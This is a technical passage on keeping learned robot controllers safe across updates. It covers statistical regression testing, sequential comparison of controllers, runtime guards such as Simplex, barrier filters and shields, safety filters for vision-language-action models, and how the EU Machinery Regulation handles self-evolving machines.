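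Smaller shares of the error budget require stronger evidence, so good updates become harder to approve. Wu and colleagues calculated how often their test would accept a candidate that beats the incumbent in 55% of paired comparisons, given at most 512 comparisons. It would accept the candidate 28.7% of the time with an error limit of 5%, but only 4.6% of the time with the tenth test's share. A different test could do better, but none could exceed 14.6% with that share and the same maximum number of comparisons. A maker that keeps to a strict budget and never increases the number of trials may eventually approve almost nothing.

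It is less clear how much harm an error budget prevents in practice. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 series of 40 proposed changes to a numerical program. In 76.5% of the series, a quick screen with eight samples let through at least one change that brought no improvement. Adding a proper test with an error budget reduced this to zero but required about nine times as many evaluations. Testing each change at the 5% level without a budget also produced no errors, and it required fewer evaluations than testing with one.

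In a different set of simulations, the budget reduced the share of series with an error from 3–4% to about 0.2%. Nearly all the errors it prevented were updates that made no difference, and it also blocked some useful updates. The guarantee does not distinguish harmless non-improving updates from disastrous ones, so a robot maker would still need separate limits on dangerous behaviour.

### Using the same test again

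Error budgets usually assume fresh data for every test. Collecting it is expensive, so developers are tempted to reuse an old test set, and may gradually fit their updates to it. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated a developer proposing 50 changes to a model that no change could improve. The developer tested each version on the same 100 cases, learned only whether it had passed, and made further changes in the same direction whenever it had.

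Without a correction for repeated testing, at least one inferior version passed in 75% of the simulations. By the end, the tests indicated that the model's score had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average. On this scale, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The simulated developer was trying to exploit the test, but a model can also get worse this way when an honest developer keeps every version that passes.

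Software teams commonly run automatic tests on every change a programmer submits. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that does this for learned models. The team writes a condition, such as requiring the new model to be at least two percentage points more accurate than the old one. The system calculates how many labelled examples the test set needs and raises an alarm when developers have used the set too often.

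The calculation allows for everything the developers could have learned from earlier results. If they see only "pass" or "fail", 32 tests can produce 2^32 histories, or about four billion, and each might lead them to a different model. The test set must be large enough to give reliable results for all of these models, but the required size grows only with the logarithm of the number of histories, so it remains manageable.

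Measuring one model's accuracy to within one percentage point with 99.99% reliability takes about 46,000 examples. Testing 32 models on the same set takes 63,000 if the developers never see the results, and 157,000 if they see pass or fail each time. Using a fresh set for every model would take about two million in total. If the developers see the results but the team replaces the set as soon as a model passes, 63,000 examples are enough, because the developers have seen only failures until then.

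Renggli and colleagues need even fewer examples when the old and new models give the same answer on at least 90% of them. For 32 comparisons with feedback, the number falls from about 642,000 to 67,000, and people need to label only the examples on which the two models disagree.

This last saving doesn't carry over well to robots, because small differences between two controllers can add up in the closed loop. Robot makers can reuse simulated scenes and starting positions, but developers can overfit to them just as they can to images. Keeping some scenes secret and replacing them regularly is a sensible precaution.

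Feng and colleagues also found a way to approve more updates under the same error budget. When a proposed update passes its test, they add its share of the budget to those of later tests. They can do this because the budget limits only the chance of at least one error in the series. A correct approval adds no error, and after a wrong one the series already contains an error, so later errors don't affect that limit. In a simulation with 15 proposed updates, most of them good, splitting the budget equally led to two approvals on average. Passing shares on raised this to 4.5, and also accounting for the similarity between successive versions raised it to as many as 5.5.

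### Stopping a comparison early

Real robot trials are slow, so engineers want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But repeating an ordinary statistical test after every trial makes a false result more likely, because each look at the data is another chance of error. A sequential test accounts for these repeated looks in advance. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents one called STEP, which spreads the allowed chance of a false result over the trials of a single comparison. Before the first trial, STEP calculates which combinations of successes and failures will justify stopping.

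One of their experiments resembles a real update. They compared two versions of a towel-folding controller from the same training run, the second with 70,000 more training steps. Over 50 trials each, the first version succeeded 56% of the time and the second 92%. STEP would have detected the difference after 19 to 23 trials of each, depending on the maximum number of trials the testers had allowed.

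Controllers with similar success rates take many more trials to compare. Two VLAs, Octo and OpenVLA, succeeded in 68% and 76% of trials at putting a carrot on a plate, but 100 trials of each were not enough to show which was better. If those were the true rates, testers would need to plan for about 500 trials of each. Across three simulated tasks, STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

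A later method, N-SCORE, also gives credit for partly finished tasks. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe a procedure much like the betting monitor for barrier certificates. After each pair of trials, the program multiplies an evidence score by

> 1 + stake × (new controller's result − old controller's result)

where each result is between 0 and 1. As with the monitor, a score of 20 is strong evidence, so the testers stop there and conclude that the new controller is better. On five simulated tasks, N-SCORE used 598 trials where a fixed plan would have used 2,000, and STEP, which counts only complete successes, used 1,280. On five real tasks, the figures were 286, 500 and 376.

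Partial credit measures something slightly different from task completion, because a controller can complete more steps on average but finish fewer tasks. Both methods also test whether the candidate is better, but a gate often requires only that it not be much worse. Engineers can adapt N-SCORE to test this weaker requirement by adding the permitted loss to the candidate's result in every trial.

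For rare failures, early stopping mostly helps testers reject bad candidates. If a controller fails once in 100 tasks, they will probably find out within a few hundred. But to show that a good one fails less than once in 10,000, they still need 30,000 tasks without a failure, and no analysis of the same trials can reduce that number.

### Statistical checking in simulation

A simulator can run thousands of trials without wearing out a robot. In statistical model checking, engineers run a controller in randomly drawn scenarios until the results support a stated limit on its failure rate. Curcio and colleagues wanted 99% confidence that their simulated controllers would violate the specification in at most 1% of scenarios. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, this takes 459 runs in a row without a violation. If a scenario produced a violation, they added it to the training data, retrained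 the controller and restarted the check from zero.

A loop like this also needs an error budget. If each round has a 1% chance of passing a bad controller, there is an 18% chance that at least one of 20 consecutive bad controllers will pass.

The result also depends on the scenarios the simulator draws. With random disturbances and runs of 1,000 steps, the unsafe cart from the running example (k = 0.35) would pass a check of 459 runs about 95% of the time. The conclusion that it fails in at most 1% of such runs would be true but would not apply to runs on a sloping floor.

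When Curcio and colleagues moved their quadrotor controllers to a more detailed simulator, two that had passed the check for a small region of starting states failed to complete the course, and one of them crashed. Controllers from the end of training, which had passed for a region 224 times as large, completed the course and later flew a real quadrotor. Both checks had used the same simulator and confidence level, so a maker that reports only a pass, without the size of the region, leaves out the most useful part of the result.

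### When versions can share evidence

A maker that updates its controller often will want to combine the trials from several versions. Suppose ten successive versions each complete 3,000 tasks without a failure. From the total of 30,000, the maker can conclude with 95% confidence that the average failure rate of the ten versions was below one in 10,000. It can't conclude this about the newest version, because the last update could have introduced a fault that the earlier versions didn't have. The newest version's own 3,000 tasks show only, with the same confidence, that its failure rate is below one in 1,000.

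To credit the newest version with its predecessors' record, engineers have to assume that it is no worse than they were. If they treat confidence as a degree of belief, they can include their doubts about this assumption:

> chance that the new version exceeds the limit ≤ chance that the old version does + chance that the new version is worse

If testers are 95% sure that the old version is within the limit, and 90% sure that the update made nothing worse, they can be at least 85% sure that the new version is within the limit too.

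*Conservative Bayesian inference* is a more careful form of this reasoning. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that assessors can seldom express all their beliefs about a system as one probability distribution. They instead state a few beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the most pessimistic conclusion that any distribution consistent with those beliefs would allow. Researchers have applied it to systems that replace an older one. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) also mentions its use in assessing self-driving cars.

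The 90% is the weak point, because comparison trials can't justify it for rare failures. Even detecting that an update has doubled a failure rate of one in 10,000 would take nearly 200,000 tasks with each version. Engineers therefore need some other reason to believe that nothing got worse. They may well have one after a small correction to the voice menu, but they usually don't after training on new tasks, since forgetting can damage behaviour that the tests don't cover, as it did with Pi0.

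Evidence about a part that no update touches is easier to combine. If an emergency brake keeps the same hardware and software through all ten versions, its successful stops under all of them can be added together. But a new controller might drive the robot faster and need the brake at speeds at which it has not been tested.

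## A fixed guard around a changing controller

A runtime guard sits between the learned controller and the motors, checks each command and replaces any that could lead to harm. Engineers prove that the robot stays safe as long as every command passes through the guard, wherever the commands come from. The proof therefore still holds when an update changes the controller but not the guard.

In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out that this proof also gets no harder as the controller becomes more complex. The controller can even be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A guard called Auto GCAS predicted the crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

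### Switching to a simple controller

The oldest of these designs, the Simplex architecture, lets engineers replace control software while the plant keeps running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) illustrates the need for it with a factory manager who refused a proven improvement because the last change to the control code had stopped the whole process.

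*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the three parts of Simplex: an unverified high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. At each step, the monitor predicts where the high-performance controller's command would take the robot. If the predicted state lies in a safe set, the monitor sends that command to the motors. Otherwise, it sends the safe controller's command. Engineers choose a set that the robot can never leave under the safe controller, so the monitor can always switch to that controller and keep the robot safe.

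In the running example, the safe controller could be u = −1.1x, which cancels the drift and leaves the cart within 0.3 of the middle. The monitor accepts any command that meets the cart's safety condition, |1.1x + u| ≤ 0.7. At x = 1, the updated controller with k = 0.35 produces −0.35, which could take the cart to 1.05. The monitor rejects this command and sends the safe controller's command, −1.1, instead.

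For a complicated robot, engineers may be unable to write down a large safe set. The monitor can instead simulate the safe controller from the predicted state. For an arm, it would check whether the arm could still brake in time after this command.

Sha and colleagues demonstrated Simplex on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps moving its base. Audience members could rewrite the controller while it ran, adding any bugs they liked. Their changes could improve the control but not make it worse. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777. The aircraft's normal flight software is new and complex, but it should keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller, which uses control laws from the older 747, can handle.

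### Making the smallest safe correction

Switching can be abrupt. At x = 1, a command of −0.40 would have been enough to keep the cart safe, but Simplex sent −1.1. A barrier-function filter looks for the safe command closest to the original one. For the cart, it solves this problem at every step:

> choose u to minimise (u − u_learned)², subject to |1.1x + u| ≤ 0.7

With k = 0.35 and x = 1, the filter changes the command from −0.35 to −0.40, and the cart reaches at most 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. The cart stays within its limits for any k, and would even if the network produced random numbers. A permitted command always exists, because −1.1x satisfies the condition everywhere on the track.

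The general version uses a function h that measures the safety margin. It is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, like the barrier certificate B with its sign reversed. The filter solves

> minimise ‖u − u_learned‖², subject to h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(current state)

The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, limits how much of the margin the robot may use up in one step. For the cart, h is 1 − |x|, and the next state must satisfy the condition even after the worst push. With γ = 1, the filter starts correcting the k = 0.35 controller when the cart is about 0.93 from the middle, while with γ = 0.5 it starts at 0.8 and corrects more gradually. A smaller γ makes the motion smoother, but the filter interferes more with the controller.

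### Removing unsafe actions

Some controllers choose from a short list of actions instead of setting a continuous command. A shield removes unsafe actions from the list before the controller chooses. In the SafeAdapt example where an unsafe action at 0.39 outranked a safe one at 0.38, a shield would make the robot take the safe one.

Unlike SafeAdapt's box of weights, a shield also protects a robot that explores by choosing at random, because the unsafe action is no longer available. But it has to run at every step for as long as the robot is in use, and engineers need a model of the world to work out which actions are unsafe. (Some researchers use "shield" for barrier filters as well.)

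### What the guard takes for granted

The cart's guard works for any k, but it relies on several other conditions:

- The model of the robot's motion is accurate.
- The sensors report the true state. If the cart is at 1 but the sensor reads 0.95, the filter allows a command of −0.345, and the cart can reach 1.055.
- The motors are strong enough. If the cart's motor can push with at most 0.35, no guard can guarantee to hold the cart once it is more than 0.5 from the middle, because the drift and the worst push together exceed 0.35. The guard would have to confine the cart to half of its track.
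- A safe command exists in every state that the guard allows. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports that when two obstacles stood close together, its filter sometimes steered the arm away from one and into the other.
- Engineers can write the hazard as a condition on something the guard measures. This is fairly easy for the distance to a person's hand and much harder for "don't give the child anything hot".

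The guard can fail if its model is wrong. Suppose a heavier payload raises the cart's factor from 1.1 to 1.2, but the guard still uses 1.1. At x = 1, the guard again approves −0.40. The cart can now reach 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.1, which is outside its limits, even though no weights have changed.

Engineers could design the guard for every factor from 1.1 to 1.2. At x = 1 it would then require a command of −0.5 or stronger. It would override a controller with k = 0.45 there, even when the cart is empty and that controller is safe.

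*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues, 2026) proposes updating the guard together with the robot. The guard keeps a simulated vehicle farther from each obstacle than its braking distance, mv²/(2F), where m is the mass, v the speed towards the obstacle and F the greatest braking force. A 50 kg robot with a braking force of 100 newtons, moving at 1 metre per second, has a braking distance of 25 cm. Carrying a 10 kg box raises this to 30 cm, so an unchanged guard would brake 5 cm too late.

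In their system, when the robot's mass or brakes change, engineers record the change in its design models, and software passes it on to the guard. The engineers then test whether the learned controller still performs well enough with the updated guard, and retrain it if it doesn't. This suits a redesign or a worn brake that a technician has measured. It won't help when a customer hands the robot a heavier box and nobody records the weight, unless the robot can weigh the box itself.

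### Robots that can't simply stop

When a guard for a tabletop robot arm finds no safe command, it can usually stop the arm. But a humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person the guard was meant to protect, and locking its joints mid-step may be no better.

Whether a humanoid can avoid a fall depends on its speed as well as its posture. In the simplest physical model, the robot is an inverted pendulum with its mass at one height. If that height is 0.9 metres, the robot can recover without a step only if

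> position of its mass + 0.3 seconds × speed

is still above its feet. Suppose its mass is 5 cm behind its toes and moving forward at 0.3 metres per second. The sum is about 4 cm beyond the toes, so the robot has to step. The guard therefore needs to know whether there is somewhere to put the foot.

Hobbs and colleagues describe safe fallbacks for other machines that can't stop, such as circling for an aeroplane or staying in a safe orbit for a spacecraft. The guard needs a state or motion that the machine can maintain indefinitely, and a backup controller that can bring the machine to it. For a humanoid, that state might be standing on both feet, so the backup has to be able to balance. If balance depends on a learned network, each update that replaces the network also changes the guard, and the guard's proof no longer applies.

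Avoiding a collision can also conflict with staying upright, because a sudden arm movement shifts the robot's weight. Similarly, an aircraft guard that handles threats one at a time may cross a no-fly boundary while avoiding the ground. A filter can reduce this problem by including all the limits in one calculation. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes tests on TOCABI, a 33-joint humanoid whose filter recalculates its commands 2,000 times a second. In the tests on the real robot, it balanced on one leg, kept its hands within position limits during tai chi movements, and avoided obstacles while a person controlled it remotely.

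### Results with vision-language-action models

A barrier filter needs only a VLA's outputs, so researchers can add one without retraining the model. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) did this with π0.5 in *VLPSA*. Their system uses depth sensors to map the occupied space around the arm. It then computes a safety function that is zero on the surface of every obstacle and positive in free space, and applies the barrier condition to hundreds of points on the arm and on any object the arm holds.

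They tested it in simulation on SafeLIBERO, a set of household tasks with obstacles near the objects or in the arm's way. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks and VLA, and added obstacles that moved into the arm's way. Its filter protects only the robot's hand. The table compares π0.5 with and without each filter.

| Filter and tasks | Runs with a collision, without filter | With filter | Task success, without filter | With filter |
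|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkinson and colleagues, all tasks | 76.9% | 8.8% | 49.1% | 55.5% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, varied target objects | 73.2% | 5.8% | 49.5% | 39.0% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, long tasks | 83.0% | 6.0% | 39.5% | 53.0% |
| Park and colleagues, moving obstacles, all tasks | 76% | 27% | 69% | 69% |
| Park and colleagues, moving obstacles, long tasks | 82.0% | 34.0% | 63.5% | 45.5% |

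Both filters prevented most collisions, but their effect on task success varied greatly between tasks. Filtering can raise the success rate because a collision often ruins the task, but it can also lower it because the VLA doesn't account for the filter. In the tasks with varied target objects, the filter sometimes pushed the arm off its path, and the VLA then kept directing the arm to pick up an object that the filter prevented it from touching. Even so, the share of runs that succeeded without a collision nearly doubled on these tasks, from 20.8% to 38.2%.

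In theory, a complete guard should have prevented every collision. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles the sensors never saw, objects that slipped in the gripper, and the simulator's simplified treatment of contact. They also compared their filter with an earlier one that protects only the hand against a single obstacle. The earlier filter succeeded more often, in 68.1% of runs, but had three times as many collisions. The two filters succeeded without a collision in similar shares of runs.

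Park and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified barrier condition is a practical margin, not a formal proof that the hand won't collide. A robot can therefore use a barrier function without having a formal safety guarantee.

Wilkinson and colleagues also ran their system on a real arm that put a banana in a bowl. The VLA planned new movements 10 times a second and the filter corrected them 150 times a second, so the filter could react to a moving hand between plans. In one continuous trial, a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way, and the arm completed the task twice without a collision. This shows that the system can run in real time, but a few trials give little evidence of how often it would fail.

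People may also switch off a guard that interrupts too often. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. A household robot's guard could therefore create a safety problem by getting in the way of the robot's tasks.

### When the guard's perception changes

A guard that depends on a learned network stays fixed only if that network does. Park and colleagues' filter treats everything as an obstacle except the object the arm is supposed to touch. It identifies that object using one of the VLA's attention heads, which are small parts of the network that weigh different areas of the image. The researchers chose this head because it focused most strongly on the right object in four recorded runs.

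An update to the VLA could shift this function to another part of the network. The filter might then treat the wrong object as the target and stop protecting it. As a precaution, the filter treats everything as an obstacle when no object clearly stands out, but this doesn't help if the head focuses firmly on the wrong object. Park and colleagues suggest that a better VLA could make the filter more reliable. By the same reasoning, a VLA that has forgotten something could make the filter less reliable when the robot needs it more. After each update, engineers would have to test the filter again and perhaps choose a new head.

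Wilkinson and colleagues' map of obstacles doesn't depend on the VLA, so changing the VLA's weights doesn't affect it. But a separate object detector finds the banana and the bowl, and the system removes them from the map so that the arm can touch them. If an updated detector mistook a hand for the banana, the system would remove the hand from the map and let the arm touch it. A maker therefore has to verify every network that feeds the guard again whenever that network's weights change.

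### NVIDIA's Halos and Agility's Digit

Sha lists three conditions for the simple part of such a system: faults in the complex software can't corrupt it, it always runs on time, and it works correctly despite those faults. If a VLA shares a computer with its guard, a crash or a slow calculation in the VLA could stop the guard from acting.

Halos for Robotics, a set of hardware and software that NVIDIA launched in June 2026, is meant to prevent this. NVIDIA says its IGX Thor computer has a "safety island" with its own power, clocks and connections, physically isolated from the processors that run the AI. One version of the software also divides the computer into two virtual machines, one for AI programs and one for safety functions. According to NVIDIA, more than 22,000 safety mechanisms check the chip for faults. Such separation also makes a robot easier to certify.

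NVIDIA also says that Agility, which makes the warehouse humanoid Digit, is building the Halos computer and software into its own system for detecting people. Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, says safety has to be "built into the robot and validated across the entire system" (Dotson, 2026, *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap*). Another part of Halos uses cameras around the workplace to detect people the robot's own sensors might miss.

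These are the companies' descriptions of their own products. If the isolation works as described, an update to the VLA can't damage the guard's software. But isolation doesn't ensure that the guard has the right payload mass, or that its detector recognises a person crouching behind a pallet. NVIDIA describes the workplace cameras as using AI perception, so an update to that software could change what the guard detects.

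### When a guard hides what the controller has lost

Anisimov and colleagues object that shields may hide the fact that a controller has forgotten safe behaviour instead of preventing it from forgetting. Suppose the cart with k = 0.35 runs on a sloping floor that pushes it by 0.3 at every step. From the seventh step on, the guard has to correct every command, and it holds the cart exactly at its limit. An observer sees the cart obey its specification, although the controller can no longer keep it safe without the guard. If the payload then changes and makes the guard's model wrong, the guard and the controller fail together.

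A controller trained with a guard can also come to depend on it. If the cart's training rewards low effort but counts only the controller's own commands as effort, the best choice is k = 0, which leaves all the control to the guard. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 controllers under different conditions and tested them with and without a guard. They concluded that training with a guard always carries a risk of dependence.

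Developers can reduce this risk by penalising unsafe commands during training, even when the guard corrects them. *CBF-RL* (2025) combines a filter with safety rewards during training, and reports that a humanoid trained this way to climb stairs still behaved safely without the filter. But removing the filter also removes the guarantee, so a maker that expects more updates has good reason to keep the guard.

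The backup controller's corrections can become training data. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022), the learned controller retrains on the backup's commands whenever the backup takes over. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) calls the learned controller the student and the backup the teacher, and aims to keep the robot safe throughout learning, whether or not the student improves.

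The best reply to the masking objection is to record every intervention, so that anyone who reads the log can see the forgetting that the guard would otherwise hide. Stolz and colleagues use the intervention rate as one measure of whether a controller still suits its robot and guard. Hobbs and colleagues also suggest recording the size of each correction and how close the robot was to its limits, which would distinguish frequent small corrections from a last-second rescue.

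The guard's interventions are useful evidence because they are more common than accidents. If the guard normally intervenes in one task in 100, about 1,800 tasks with each version of the controller are enough to detect a doubling of that rate. For a failure that normally happens once in 10,000 tasks, detecting a doubling takes nearly 200,000 tasks with each version.

Some evidence suggests that the intervention rate reflects a controller's ability. *Back on Track* (2026) describes a monitor that detects when a robot is drifting off its task and calls a planner to correct it. In 3,000 paired simulated trials, it intervened in 94% of the runs that the controller would have failed and 16% of those that it would have completed. On a task with a 98% success rate, it intervened in only 5 of 300 trials. The interventions rescued 369 runs but caused 102 others to fail. This monitor protects task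 success rather than safety, but a safety guard could give similar information. In one version of a pendulum experiment in *Learning When to Act* (2026), the guard acted on 80.6% of steps, a clear sign that the learned controller contributed little to controlling the pendulum.

A maker could add the intervention rate to its regression gate and reject a candidate that needs the guard much more often than the incumbent. It would have to compare the two on the same kind of work, because a robot in a crowded kitchen needs more corrections than one in an empty corridor. The test conditions also matter, because under random disturbances the cart with k = 0.35 hardly ever gets far enough out to need a correction, so its log would show almost as few corrections as the safe controller's.

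A falling intervention rate can also mean that the guard is missing hazards. If an update made the hand detector worse, the guard would intervene less often, and the drop would look like an improvement in the log.

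## How law and standards treat controllers that change

Engineers have to work out whether a drop in interventions is good news. The law decides whether anyone outside the company must look at an update before it goes out. Most product law assumes a finished machine, which the manufacturer assesses, declares safe and sells. For products that keep changing, lawmakers have four main tools:

- **Freeze the product.** The authority approves one version, which may not learn in service.
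- **Reassess after a significant change.** Small changes go ahead, but larger ones need a new assessment.
- **Approve changes in advance.** The manufacturer describes future changes, and how it will test them, in its first application.
- **Certify the update process.** The authority audits how the manufacturer prepares, checks and delivers updates.

### Freezing the approved version

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, takes the strictest approach. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers networks that assist a human crew or work alongside one, but only if they finish learning before approval and stay frozen afterward.

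The manufacturer can still replace a frozen network later. European aircraft rules class every change to an approved design as minor or major, and EASA normally has to approve major ones. Freezing the network between releases suits evidence that applies to one set of weights, such as a proof for a network as small as the ACAS-Xu ones. Incremental verification could shorten the work for the next version. But an aircraft that meets a new hazard can't learn from it until the next approved release.

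### When a change to a machine is "substantial"

The main law for most robots sold in Europe will be *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. It excludes road vehicles and machines built for temporary research use in laboratories. It also excludes household appliances that fall under certain electrical or radio rules, but it doesn't define "household appliance", so it is unclear whether the regulation covers a domestic humanoid.

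Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for it, including a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the rules. (Consumers who modify their own machines for their own use are exempt.) A change is substantial only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Someone makes it, by physical or digital means, after the machine has gone on sale or into use.
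- It is "not foreseen or planned by the manufacturer".
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

A change that the manufacturer planned is therefore never a substantial modification, however much it alters the machine's behaviour. If the maker of the cart in the running example had planned from the start to retrain its controller, the update from k = 0.5 to k = 0.35 would not be a substantial modification, even though it lets the cart leave its limits.

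The manufacturer would still have other duties under the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023). The binding text requires the original risk assessment to cover hazards that are foreseeable from the intended evolution of a self-evolving machine. According to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the regulation, the assessment should also cover software updates foreseen at the time of sale. A manufacturer that has reason to believe a machine no longer meets the rules must correct, withdraw or recall it.

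The regulation doesn't set out how detailed a plan has to be. A maker could plan to retrain the controller every month on fleet data, but that schedule alone would leave very little to assess, because the future weights don't exist yet. The maker would have something definite to assess if it could prove that all future weights will stay in a certified region, or that a fixed guard keeps the robot safe whatever the weights are.

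The last condition also produces odd results for unplanned changes, because it makes the threshold depend on the kind of protection needed and only indirectly on how dangerous the robot has become. Suppose a factory owner retrains a robot on site, and the robot loses the ability to carry hot liquids without spilling them. The risk has increased, but the change arguably isn't substantial, because the remedy is more training rather than a new guard.

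Importers and distributors face a stricter test. The law treats them as the manufacturer if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance.

### Outside assessment of learned safety functions

Most machine makers may assess their own products. One exception covers systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". Their makers must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm this requirement.

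A safety function carries out a protective measure, and its failure could increase a risk. A network that detects people and stops the robot clearly performs one, but a VLA that packs boxes probably doesn't if a separate guard keeps people safe. The law therefore gives makers a reason to keep the guard separate and free of machine learning, since they could then update the VLA without involving a notified body.

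Notified bodies have agreed among themselves to assess only the embedded learning system, not the whole machine, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). This keeps costs down, but it leaves the manufacturer to assess some interactions between that system and the rest of the machine. If an update makes the arm faster, for example, an unchanged person detector may no longer give enough warning.

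The manufacturer can choose one of three procedures. In type examination, the body examines a design, and the manufacturer then ensures that each product matches it. The certificate lasts at most five years, and changes that may affect conformity need further approval. A manufacturer retraining its person detector every month could find this approval very slow. In full quality assurance, the body approves and audits the manufacturer's system for designing and checking products, which suits frequent updates better. In unit verification, the body examines each machine individually.

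### Does a frozen network count as "self-evolving"?

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company that sells third-party assessments, argues that the term covers any network that learned its behaviour in training, even if its weights never change after sale, because the risks come from the learned behaviour regardless of when it was learned. On this reading, most machine-learning safety components would need assessment by a notified body.

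The best argument for a narrow reading is in the recitals, which exempt software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network can't learn on the machine, but nobody programmed its behaviour in the ordinary sense, so it may not meet the second half of the description. The recitals also give dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity as reasons for outside assessment. At least the first two apply as much to a frozen network as to one that keeps learning.

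The narrow reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words better, while the broad one better fits the stated reasons. It is unclear how either applies to fleet learning through numbered releases. Each robot runs a frozen network, but its behaviour evolves from month to month as the maker trains replacements on the fleet's data. A maker could claim that nothing on the robot evolves, which would be correct for each version but misleading because the product's behaviour changes between releases.

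The dispute matters more for person detectors that a robot maker builds into its own machine than for those that companies sell as separate safety components. Detectors sold separately also fall under another category of the regulation, which lets manufacturers assess their own products only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. (Harmonised standards are European technical standards that count as evidence of compliance once the EU has published a reference to them.) Until such standards cover learned detectors, a notified body has to assess the ones sold separately under either reading.

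The European Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation, but it won't settle the matter, because binding interpretation is up to the EU's Court of Justice, as officials confirmed at the *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025). According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the expert group endorsed the first four chapters of the Commission's guide on 5 November 2026, but the drafting group had not fully agreed the text on AI safety functions. The answer may affect few products so far, since a representative of the European standards bodies observed at the 2025 meeting that not many machines appeared to use AI-based safety systems.

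### Limits on learning, and records of versions

However "self-evolving" is interpreted, the European Union's regulation limits what a machine may learn. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase. Self-evolving machines with some autonomy must also stay within their defined task and movement space and remain correctable at any time.

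These requirements resemble the technical idea of a safe set. They allow learning as long as it can't lead to danger, so the manufacturer needs evidence about every controller the learning might produce. A certified weight region or a proven guard could provide that evidence, whereas a good test score covers only the current version.

The regulation also requires several kinds of record:

| Record | What it covers | How long |
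|---|---|---|
| Installed software | Software the machine needs to operate safely, in an easily accessible form | At all times |
| Evidence of changes | Interventions in the software, and modifications to it or its configuration | No period given |
| Version log | Versions of safety software uploaded after sale or first use, and data about interventions | Five years after each upload |
| Decision data | Safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines | One year after collection |

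The version log would help investigators link an accident to an update, but it covers only safety software. If a separate guard performs the safety functions, the log may omit the VLA's versions, although the machine must still collect evidence that its software changed. The text also refers to software "installed" on the machine or "uploaded", so it is unclear how these duties would apply to new weights that never reach the robot. AgiBot's 96-robot fleet, for example, ran its controller on cloud servers.

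The one-year limit can also make it hard to tell whether an update caused a fault. If the fault is discovered 13 months after the update, investigators may have data about the new version's decisions but none about the old version's.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" AI systems, including some that are safety components of other products. Robot makers had expected to comply with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. But the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of 8 July 2026, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk requirements don't apply directly (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The EU published the law on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), and it took effect on 27 July.

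The Commission must instead write the requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by a law. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer should in principle no longer need separate assessments for its AI safety component and the complete machine.

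The new rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. They must also reflect its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Until machinery has its own standards for high-risk AI, systems that follow the AI Act's standards will be presumed to comply.

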